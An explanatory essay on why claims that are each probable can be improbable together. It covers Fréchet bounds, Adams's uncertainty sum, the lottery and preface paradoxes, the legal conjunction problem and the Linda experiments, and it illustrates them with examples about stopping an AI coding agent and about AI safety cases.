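# The joint probability of individually probable claims in AI risk and failure diagnosis

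## Can several probable claims be improbable together?

The joint probability of a set of claims is the probability that all of them are true. It can be low even when each claim is likely on its own, depending on how many claims there are and how they depend on one another. Forecasts about artificial intelligence, arguments that it could cause a catastrophe, and diagnoses of why a model failed tend to require several claims to be true at once, so anyone who makes or judges one has to get from the probabilities of the individual claims to their joint probability. The mathematics is elementary, but people often overestimate how much it can establish.

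Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs and executes them without a person approving each step. Its safety lead wants to know whether her staff could stop the agent within an hour if it began to do damage. She thinks they could if five claims are true: the log is complete, the monitor detects damaging commands, the paging system works, the duty rota has no gaps, and the off switch works. She gives each claim a probability of 0.8. How probable is it that all five are true?

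Her five probabilities of 0.8 are consistent with any joint probability from 0 to 0.8. The joint probability would be about 0.33, the product of the five figures, if the claims were independent, and 0.8 if they were always all true or all false together. To narrow the range, she has to say something about how the claims depend on one another.

### Degrees of belief and their rules

A probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, philosophers and cognitive scientists commonly model opinion this way and treat learning as a change in these numbers.

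Edgington (1995) argues in *The Logic of Uncertainty* that we need degrees of belief, because sorting claims into believed, disbelieved and neither is too coarse to explain what people do. Two sailors both believe that there will be no storm, but one is virtually certain and takes his boat out, while the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not and stays ashore. Edgington grants that real degrees of belief are seldom precise. She treats exact numbers as an idealisation and trusts a result only if small changes in them do not overturn it. The same caution applies to every figure below.

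Edgington bases her case that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability on a single principle, which is that if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's degrees of belief in them have to add up to 1. To support this principle, she gives the example of Mary, who thinks that each of three horses has a 50% chance of winning a race that exactly one of them will win. Mary therefore accepts a bet on each horse that pays her £12 if it wins and costs her £10 if it loses. Whichever horse wins, she collects £12 once and pays £10 twice, so she loses £8. She did not intend to lose money, and the only obvious fault in her reasoning is that her three probabilities add up to 1.5.

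The vocabulary is small:

- The *conjunction* "A and B" is the claim that both are true, and the *disjunction* "A or B" is the claim that at least one is.
- The *marginal probability* of a claim, P(A), is its probability taken by itself, whatever is true of the others.
- The *joint probability* of several claims is the probability of their conjunction.
- The *conditional probability* P(B given A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so long as P(A) is above zero.
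- Two claims are *independent* if supposing one true leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

"Probable" means above one half, unless a sentence gives a higher threshold. The safety lead's five figures are marginal probabilities, but she wants a joint probability.

### Why a conjunction is never more probable than its parts

The proof takes two lines.

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), because A is true either with B or without it.

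P(A and not B) cannot be negative, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

By the same reasoning, "A and B" can't be more probable than B. Treating "A and B" as a single claim extends the result to three or more claims, so the joint probability of a set never exceeds the probability of its least probable member. If the safety lead discovered a fault and lowered the probability of the off-switch claim to 0.3, the joint probability of all five claims could not exceed 0.3, however probable the other four were.

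People who accept the rule in symbols can easily forget it in prose. "The off switch works, because a technician tested it on Monday" adds a detail to "the off switch works", and that detail may make the claim easier to believe. It cannot make the claim more probable, since whenever the longer claim is true, the shorter one is too. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the longer claim more probable the conjunction fallacy.

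An upper limit does not yet give the joint probability itself. For that there is the *chain rule*, which comes straight from the definition of conditional probability. For two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). For n claims:

P(all n) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier claims)

The chain rule holds for any claims in any order, provided that no condition in it has probability zero. Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead is reliable only when each conditional probability in the chain equals the matching marginal one. Full independence guarantees this, but with more than two claims, independence between each pair is not enough. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three claims: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two show the same face. Each claim has probability one half, and any two of them are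 independent. Multiplying gives one eighth for all three, but the true probability is one quarter, because the third claim must be true if both coins show heads.

By the chain rule, adding a claim lowers the joint probability only to the extent that the claim might be false when the earlier ones are true. Suppose the safety lead adds a sixth claim, that the company has an off switch. The off switch can't work unless it exists, so given the earlier claim that it works, the sixth claim has probability 1 and the joint probability stays the same.

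### The lowest and highest joint probability

The conditional probabilities are often unknown, but the marginal probabilities still limit the joint probability. These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds* after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in 1935, though they are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. Edgington illustrates them with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, one 0.9 long and the other 0.8. The box represents all the possibilities, each match represents those in which one claim is true, and the overlap represents those in which both are true. The matches measure 1.7 end to end, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. They can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. The joint probability of two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

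For any number of claims, the upper bound is the smallest marginal probability. The lower bound is the sum of the marginal probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that comes out negative. Where all n claims have the same probability p, the bounds simplify:

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ p

Under independence the joint probability is p to the power n, which always falls inside this range.

| Probability of each claim (p) | Number of claims (n) | Lowest possible | Under independence | Highest possible |
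|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.95 |

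Several probable claims can be improbable together, and two are enough. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.6, their joint probability is 0.36. At 0.8 each, it takes four independent claims for the joint probability to fall below one half (0.41), and at 0.95 each, it takes fourteen.

Both extremes in the table can arise in practice. Suppose the company had money to maintain only four of the five safeguards, and the safety lead has no idea which one it neglected. If the neglected safeguard is sure to fail and the others are sure to work, each safeguard works with probability 0.8, but the probability that all five work is zero, as shown in the row for five claims at 0.8. Now suppose instead that all five safeguards run on one server, which is up with probability 0.8, and that nothing else can go wrong with them. Then either all five work or none do, so the joint probability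 is 0.8, although each safeguard has the same marginal probability as in the first case.

In every row, the joint probability under independence is closer to the lowest possible value than to the highest, so multiplying the marginal probabilities does not give a neutral midpoint. If the claims support one another, the product will be too low, possibly by a large amount.

How probable must each claim be before the conjunction is safe whatever the dependence? Setting the lower bound to one half gives 1 − n(1 − p) ≥ 1/2, which rearranges to:

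p ≥ 1 − 1/(2n)

For two claims to be at least 50% probable together under any dependence, each needs a probability of 0.75. Five claims need 0.9 each, ten need 0.95 and twenty need 0.975. Claims below these thresholds may still be probable together, but their individual probabilities don't guarantee it. If the claims are independent, the thresholds are slightly lower, at about 0.71, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.97. To guarantee a higher joint probability t, each of n claims needs a probability of 1 − (1 − t)/n. For example, ten claims need 99.5% each to be jointly 95% probable under any dependence.

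Better algebra cannot fix this, because the probability of a conjunction is not a function of the probabilities of its parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. This differs from ordinary logic, where the truth or falsity of "A and B" depends only on the truth or falsity of A and of B. John Pollock complains more generally in *Probable Probabilities* that newcomers expect to compute many probabilities from a few basic ones, which the probability calculus alone does not allow. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study several standard forms of inference in which adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion. The range also widens in the table, where claims that each have a probability of 0.8 have a joint probability between 0.6 and 0.8 if there are two of them, and between 0 and 0.8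 if there are five.

### Adams's uncertainty sum

The lower bound has a second life in the theory of argument. Call the probability that a claim is false its *uncertainty*, so that a claim at 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.2. A conjunction is false when at least one of its parts is, and the probability of that cannot exceed the parts' uncertainties added together. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this the basis of a logic for uncertain premises: in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. (Patrick Suppes proved the theorem in 1966, and Edgington credits Adams with recognising its importance.)

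If premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as their conjunction, because it is true whenever they all are. The Fréchet lower bound for the conjunction is therefore also a lower bound for the conclusion. For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of two premises must assign at least 0.98 to anything that follows from them. With a million premises, the bound can be zero even if each premise is almost certain, as in the lottery paradox, where each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win.

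High probability in an argument's stated premises guarantees a minimum probability for its conclusion only if the premises entail the conclusion. Edgington compares two cases with the same numbers. If it is 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, then it is at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the same probabilities apply to tennis matches, they set no minimum on the probability that Mary will beat Sue, because Mary could beat John and John could beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

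The theorem also sets no upper limit on the probability of the conclusion. The safety lead's staff might stop the agent even if the paging system failed, because an engineer happened to be watching the screen. A low joint probability for the premises shows that one argument gives weak support, not that the conclusion is improbable. When a conclusion could come true in several ways, engineers use richer tools such as fault trees and Bayesian networks.

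How bad can the worst case get? Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give a partial converse. If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, and the premises are consistent with one another, then some pattern of dependence makes its uncertainty equal to the full sum, or makes its probability zero if the sum reaches 1. With premises of uncertainty ε, they conclude, a reasoner who wants any guarantee at all must keep to 1/ε premises or build in some redundancy. (Strictly the number has to be below 1/ε. Five premises at 0.8 make exactly 1/0.2, and the neglected safeguard has already shown that their joint probability can be zero.)

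Redundant premises can keep a conclusion probable even when they are unlikely to all be true. Adams and Levine imagine 1,000 survey records, each stating that a particular person is a Democrat and each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The bounds guarantee no minimum probability above zero for the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats, and under independence its probability is about two in a billion. But the claim that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, however the errors are correlated, because it doesn't depend on any single record. People who reason from many uncertain data usually, and rightly, draw conclusions of this looser kind.

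Adams and Levine also argue that independence, which matters whenever probabilities are multiplied, is an inductive assumption. It is a claim about the world that needs evidence, so it can't be taken for granted as part of the logic. Some arguments that look purely deductive depend entirely on this assumption, and without it their conclusions may have a probability of zero.

These formulas also come up in building AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, for claims about a system's safety. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto of one method for constructing such arguments, states that confidence in a claim is ideally the product of the confidences in its subclaims, provided that the subclaims are independent. It suggests that between 15 and 25 "high" confidences might multiply to a "medium". If "high" stood for 0.97, the product would be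 0.63 for 15 claims and 0.47 for 25.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to a fragment of a case about cyber misuse. The fragment supports the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components: three claims that each rest on evidence, and four side-claims that justify the steps between them. Using modest illustrative figures, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three evidential claims, they multiplied the components and got 0.2 for the whole. Subtracting the total doubt from 1 instead gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. They calculated that reaching 95% for the whole would require about 99.3% for each of the seven components. They expect that to be extremely hard, and the fragment is only a small part of a much larger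 argument.

The two methods disagreed over the modest figures but almost agree at that level (99.27% by multiplication, 99.29% by adding doubts). They differ only in how they count double failures, which are even rarer than single failures when failures are very rare. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding doubts gives a bound that holds however the failures depend on each other. The bound is exact when no two components can fail together, which makes their failures far from independent.

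### When claims rise and fall together

Claims about one company, model or technology are rarely independent, because the same underlying facts bear on all of them. In a version of the coding agent example with different numbers, the safety lead does not know how well the company maintains its equipment. There is a 0.8 probability that it does so properly, in which case each of her five claims has probability 0.95. There is a 0.2 probability that it does not, in which case each claim has probability 0.3. Given either state of maintenance, the claims are independent.

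The marginal probability of each claim averages over the two possibilities:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

Multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives 0.82⁵, or 0.37. The true joint probability averages over the same two possibilities, but takes the fifth power inside each:

0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.3⁵ = 0.62

The safeguards will probably all work, although multiplying their five marginal probabilities of 0.82 gives a joint probability below one half. The five figures are correct, and the error comes entirely from treating them as independent.

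The chain rule shows why multiplying the marginals gives too low a figure. The first claim has probability 0.820. Given the first, the second has probability 0.902, and the next three have 0.934, 0.945 and 0.948, each conditional on all the earlier claims. The product of the five is 0.62. The probabilities rise because each true claim is evidence of proper maintenance, which multiplying the marginals ignores. Supposing that the log is complete raises the probability of proper maintenance from 0.8 to 0.93. Supposing that four claims are true raises it to 0.998, so the fifth claim has almost the 0.95 probability it would have in a well-run company.

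Dependence between claims can lower their joint probability as well as raise it. The claims about the company that neglected one of its five safeguards were also dependent, and if four of them were true, the fifth had to be false. Shared causes tend to push the joint probability above the product of the individual probabilities, whereas competition for money, staff or time can push it below. If five claims each have a probability of 0.82, their joint probability can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.82, and the safety lead can only narrow that range by using what she knows about the company.

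### Evidence that supports each claim and undermines both

The discussion so far concerns probabilities at one moment. The effect of new evidence is also surprising, and it matters to anyone who gathers support for an account one part at a time.

Suppose a company's chatbot starts giving worse answers overnight. An engineer considers two claims, A, that someone changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and B, that someone changed the index it uses to look up documents. She starts with the probabilities in the first column below. Then she learns from a change log either that exactly one claim is true or that the claims are both true or both false. She removes the cases this rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

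| | Before | Exactly one is true | Both or neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Marginal probability of A** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| **Marginal probability of B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

If the record shows exactly one change, the probability of each claim rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while the probability that both are true falls from 0.2 to 0. The record rules out the substantial possibility that nobody changed anything, which makes A and B each more probable, but it also rules out the only case in which both are true. An engineer who noted "supports A" on one page and "supports B" on another would be right both times, but might well conclude that both changes happened, which the same record rules out.

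Evidence can also make each claim less probable while making their conjunction more probable. If the record shows both changes or neither, the probabilities of A and B each fall from 0.4 to 0.33, while the probability of their conjunction rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009), in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*, show that this can happen. They also show that evidence can support a conjunction more than it supports either part, under conditions that are the same for ten different measures of support.

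Part of the surprise comes from the word "confirmed". In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Wesley Salmon discusses Rudolf Carnap's observation that the word has two distinct meanings. A confirmed theory may be nearly certain given the evidence, or the evidence may only have made it more probable than it was. If two claims are confirmed in the first sense, with a probability of 0.99 each, the Fréchet bounds guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.98, however the evidence supports them. But if the evidence has only raised each claim from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability that both are true may be zero.

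## Can one accept each claim and reject the whole?

People who assign probabilities to claims still have to decide which ones to assert or act on. An auditor who gives a finding a probability of 0.99 will usually report it as fact. Philosophers call this accepting or believing the claim. On the *threshold view*, a person should accept a claim exactly when its probability reaches some threshold, which may depend on how bad a mistake would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives thresholds for courts by comparing the harms of different mistakes. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting has the lower expected harm only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

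The trouble starts when someone combines the claims she has accepted, because each can be above the threshold while their conjunction is below it.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg pointed out the problem in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* works through it for a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, using a threshold of 0.99:

1. Ticket 1 has a 0.99 probability of losing, so a rational person accepts that it will lose.
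2. Every other ticket has the same probability of losing, so she accepts the same about each of them.
3. She conjoins these 100 claims and accepts that every ticket will lose.
4. She also accepts that not every ticket will lose, which is certain.
5. She conjoins the last two claims and accepts a contradiction.

Three principles took her there, and each looks reasonable by itself:

- High probability is enough for rational acceptance.
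- Anyone who rationally accepts two claims may accept their conjunction.
- Nobody should accept a contradiction.

David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 raises the same problem without a lottery. In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in it. He had good reason to believe each statement in the book, and good reason to believe that some of them were false. The 1982 reprint does have three pages of corrections. If Wilder could conjoin his beliefs, he would rationally believe both that every statement in the book was true and that some were false.

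Suppose the auditor's report contains 100 independent findings, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the report probably contains at least one error.

At a threshold of 0.99, the auditor can accept each of 100 findings, but she cannot accept that they are all true. She also cannot accept that at least one is false, because the probability of that is only 0.63. A report would need 459 such findings before "this report contains an error" reached 0.99 too, and she would then accept 460 claims that cannot all be true. But the principles already conflict at 100 findings, because conjoining the findings commits her to a claim that is more likely false than true.

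### Giving up conjunction

Kyburg gave up the second principle. He held that it is irrational to believe a claim that cannot be true, but that it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true together. Richard Foley later defended much the same position, arguing that people who avoided every known inconsistency would have to abandon too many well-supported beliefs.

The auditor's report shows why this is appealing. She cannot tell from her evidence which finding to withdraw, and whichever she picked would almost certainly be true. To guarantee a joint probability of 0.99 however the findings depend on one another, she would need a probability of 0.9999 for each, which few auditors could reach.

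The main objection to tolerating inconsistent beliefs is that people learn by resolving them. A philosophical paradox is commonly a handful of plausible claims that cannot all be true, and the usual response is to look for one to reject. If inconsistency were tolerable, there would seem to be no reason to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Kyburg's behalf that inconsistency matters less when it is spread over many claims. The uncertainty sum from the previous section gives a firmer reason to look when the claims are few. If n claims are inconsistent, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a probability no higher than 1 − 1/n. Among four inconsistent claims, at least one must have a probability of 0.75 or below, and it is worth finding. Among 100, every claim can have a probability of 0.99, as in the lottery.

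Roy Sorensen's example of a modest logic student is harder to deal with. She has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only tautologies (statements true by their logical form) and contradictions. She believes each of her answers, but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, it is a contradiction, and she believes it. If none is wrong, then "at least one is wrong" denies a conjunction of tautologies, which makes that belief a contradiction. She believes a contradiction either way, without conjoining any of her beliefs. The example is a problem for the standard probability rules as well as for Kyburg, since those rules give every tautology a probability of 1 and so cannot represent her doubt.

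A more ordinary problem is that people accept claims partly so they can reason from them without going back to the probabilities. Without conjunction, the auditor can't do that freely, because a conclusion that needs even two of her findings may fall below her threshold. She still has to keep track of the probabilities, so it is unclear what accepting the findings has added.

### Giving up the threshold

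Another response is to deny that high probability is enough to justify accepting a claim. People are reluctant to say they know that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose, but they will say so once they have read the result in a newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. In Charles Nesson's example, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard, one takes no part, and nothing more is known. A prisoner picked at random is guilty with a probability of 0.99, but most people think a court should not convict him on that figure alone. If statistics alone never justify acceptance, the lottery argument fails at its first step, because nobody should accept that ticket 1 will lose.

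This helps much less with the preface paradox. The auditor has proper evidence for each finding, such as documents and interviews, so she may accept all 100 without relying on a probability threshold. Smith (2022), in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, observes that there are familiar ways to answer both paradoxes and still let people accept the conjunction of the claims they accept. One way is to treat the auditor's expectation of error as another bare statistic, drawn from how often reports like hers contain mistakes. She may then accept the whole report, but its probability of being entirely correct is 0.37, so she would be foolish to bet on it at even odds.

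Raising the threshold to certainty avoids that result but leaves almost nothing to accept, since newspapers, memories and auditors can all be wrong. It may not even work, because in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, as Smith has pointed out elsewhere, each ticket can have a probability of 1 of losing although one of them will win.

Some scientists would drop acceptance and report only probabilities. That is consistent, and often best for a forecast. But a court has to find for one side, and the auditor has to decide whether to sign the report.

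### Leitgeb's stability theory

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) tries to keep both conjunction and a version of the threshold view. On his theory, a person believes a claim only if it stays probable under every supposition consistent with her beliefs.

To apply the theory with "probable" meaning above one half, she lists the possibilities she distinguishes and looks for a set in which each possibility is more probable than everything outside the set combined. Such a set is stable because its probability stays above one half even under the worst supposition, which leaves only the set's least probable member and everything outside the set. A set with probability 1 is also stable. She believes that the truth lies in the set, and she believes whatever follows from that.

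Suppose the auditor has two findings, A and B, and is certain that at least one is true.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Marginal probability of each finding | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With an ordinary threshold just above one half, the auditor in the first case accepts A and accepts B, although their conjunction is probably false. On Leitgeb's theory, she believes neither. If she supposes that the findings are not both true, the probability of A falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so A is not stable. In the second case, the probability that both findings are true is 0.6, which is more than all the other possibilities combined, so she may believe A, B and their conjunction.

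This restores conjunction because all her beliefs follow from a single claim. If A and B each follow from it, so does "A and B", and since the claim is possible, no contradiction can follow. She also keeps a threshold, but she can no longer fix it in advance. It is 0.6 in the second case, and in the first she may believe only what is certain. Sometimes more than one set is stable. Staffel notes that some versions of the theory then base the threshold on the strongest available claim, while Leitgeb's 2014 paper leaves the choice open.

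The drawback is that her beliefs depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose that in the second case she also considers whether a fair coin, tossed in another building, landed heads. Each possibility splits in two, so "both, and heads" has a probability of 0.3, as does "both, and tails". Neither is more probable than the remaining 0.4, so the set is no longer stable. She must give up A and B, although she has learned nothing about either of them.

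In the report of 100 findings, the auditor may believe that finding 1 is true if she asks only about that finding. If she asks only whether the report is free of errors, she may believe that it isn't, because the probability of at least one error is 0.63. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false findings, the only uncertain claim she may believe about them is that at least one is true. Any stronger claim fails because the many combinations with one more error, which it excludes, are together more probable than a single combination it allows.

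Leitgeb answers that the question under discussion determines how the possibilities are divided, so "Will my ticket lose?" and "Which ticket will win?" can properly lead to different beliefs. This is plausible for a conversation about a lottery, but a long report is a harder case because its readers ask about single findings and about the whole in the same sitting.

### The conjunction problem in court

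Courts face the same difficulty. In most civil cases the claimant must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers often read as a probability above one half. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that this reading fails when a claim has several elements. If a claimant proves two independent elements to a probability of 0.7 each, their joint probability is 0.49, so by the same standard she has proved each element but not her case. Cohen concluded that ordinary probability is the wrong measure of legal proof, and he defended that view against a critic in *On Analyzing the Standards of Forensic Evidence*.

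Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, think the problem matters little. Suppose a negligence claim has three elements (breach of duty, causation and damages), each with a probability of 0.6, for a product of 0.216. There is a paradox only if proving every element is *sufficient* to win. If it is merely *necessary*, the claimant must also prove the whole claim, and she loses without inconsistency. Dale Nance made this point in 1986. Schwartz and Sober argue that most American jurisdictions instruct juries consistently with it, though the forms on which some juries answer separate questions are less clear. Ronald Allen and Sarah Jehl read the instructions as making proof of every element sufficient.

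Schwartz and Sober add that the elements of a claim are rarely independent, so 0.216 understates the probability of the whole claim. If causation has a probability of 0.9 given a breach, and damages 0.95 given both, the whole claim has a probability of 0.51 and the claimant wins. They don't guarantee that dependence will always raise it above 0.5, and some claimants who prove every element will still lose. That seems right to me as a matter of accuracy, if the court aims to order payment only when the defendant is probably liable.

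Other replies change how the court measures proof. Philip Dawid proposed using likelihood ratios, which divide the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. He showed that, when support is suitably measured, several independent testimonies together support a conjunction more than any one of them supports its own part. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak found that the ratio for the conjunction can be lower than the ratios for the parts, so the paradox can return.

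Clermont's *Death of Paradox* uses fuzzy logic, in which a conjunction is as strong as its weakest part, so three elements at 0.6 each give 0.6 for the whole. If these values were probabilities, the rule would always give the highest joint probability that the elements allow. In the lottery, it would give 0.99 to the claim that every ticket loses.

Edward Cheng would have the court compare whole accounts. With two independent elements at 0.7, the claimant's account (both true) has a probability of 0.49. The defendant has three possible accounts, with probabilities of 0.21 (only the first true), 0.21 (only the second) and 0.09 (neither). The claimant's account is the most probable, so she wins. Urbaniak objects that Cheng has divided the defence into three, when the defendant need only say that the elements are not both true, which has a probability of 0.51. The verdict depends on how the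 court divides the possibilities, as belief does on Leitgeb's theory. Under Cheng's method, a claimant with three independent elements at 0.6 would win even though her account is 78% likely to be false, because the most probable rival account has a probability of only 0.144.

Allen and Michael Pardo, who oppose probabilistic standards, want courts to judge each side's account as a whole by how well it explains the evidence. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan also want courts to judge the whole, but by its probability. They argue that a court should estimate the probability of the entire claim given all the evidence, without building it up from separate verdicts on the elements. Di Bello's *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof* (2019) also defends a probabilistic reading against Allen and Pardo. The holistic approach handles dependence between the elements correctly, but it does not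 preserve the principle that proving each part proves the whole.

The outcome also depends on how the law divides the elements between claim and defence. *My Muddled Musings about L.J. Cohen's Conjunction Paradox* (2010), a blog post on evidence law, describes a claim with four elements, three of which the law could treat as defences instead. If the elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of all four is 0.24, which is what the claimant has if she must prove them together. If she must prove only one, and the defendant must disprove the others one by one, she wins on the same evidence.

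### What the writer of a long report may assert

Giving up unrestricted conjunction is the least disruptive option for the auditor. She can print each finding without qualification, since each reaches a probability of 0.99. She should not print that all 100 are correct, or write a summary that relies on every one of them, which amounts to the same assertion. She can say that the report probably contains an error without withdrawing any finding, because she has no reason to suspect one more than another.

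Like Adams and Levine with their survey records, she can also make a weaker claim about the whole. If the findings are independent, the probability that at least 96 of them are true is 0.997, so that claim passes the same test as the individual findings. If she can't assume independence, the probability that more than 90 are true is still at least 0.9.

A conclusion drawn from several findings needs its own probability. A recommendation that follows from five findings has a probability of at least 0.95, which may be high enough to justify a cheap precaution but too low to justify closing a plant. If a decision depends on all 100 findings, the auditor should state their joint probability and what dependence she assumed between them.

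## Why do people judge detailed accounts too probable?

A detailed account is a conjunction, so every detail that might be false lowers its probability. Yet people often find an account more probable once someone has added a motive, a cause or a fitting description. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, using short problems in which two probabilities have a clear correct order. Large majorities get the order wrong, but psychologists still disagree about how much of the error comes from people's reasoning and how much from the wording of the questions.

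### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave participants a description of a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she studied philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to suggest an active feminist and not a bank teller. Participants then ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

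The longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one, but 89% of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked it higher. So did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science.

These were *direct* tests, in which each participant saw both statements. In the *indirect* version, one group ranked a list containing the longer statement, and another ranked a list containing its two parts. Tversky and Kahneman expected people who saw both statements to notice the problem and correct themselves, but the average ranks hardly differed between the two versions. With 1 as the most probable rank, the untrained students gave the longer statement an average of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4 in both versions.

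The researchers then made the comparison more obvious by showing 142 students only the two statements and asking which was more probable, and 85% chose the longer one. These students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". To discourage that reading, the researchers asked 119 others to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. Even when the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students made the error.

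Expertise in the subject did not help either. In five medical problems given to 103 internists, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, for example, they ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have, so they had not read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis without shortness of breath".

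Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the percentages do not measure how common such errors are in general. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

### Forecasts that include a cause

The same paper reports a test of predictions. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the probabilities of several events in 1983. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll, and their average was 3.1%. (Both averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages.) Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so the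 second event cannot be more probable.

That July, 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A separate group gave a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations 0.47%, more than three times as much. Popular retellings sometimes misreport the 1983 paper's figures as 1% and 4%. The forecasters also gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to a dramatic rise in oil prices *and* a 30% fall in consumption.

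*Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum essay that applies these results to futurists' predictions, points out that using separate groups rules out a possible misreading. People in the first group could not have read the question as "a suspension but no invasion", because they had seen no mention of an invasion.

The disadvantage is that no forecaster contradicted herself. Tversky and Kahneman call such results "conjunction errors" and reserve "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The second group may have found the invasion story too convincing. Or the first group may have estimated too low because it failed to think of an invasion, and the added detail was a useful reminder. So when a detailed forecast seems more probable than its outcome alone, a reader should consider raising the estimate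 for the outcome as well as lowering the estimate for the forecast.

### How the error might arise

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result by *representativeness*, which is how well a case fits a stereotype or some other model. People asked for a probability judge the fit instead, and Linda fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller". When 88 other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The average ranks for probability and resemblance correlated at 0.98.

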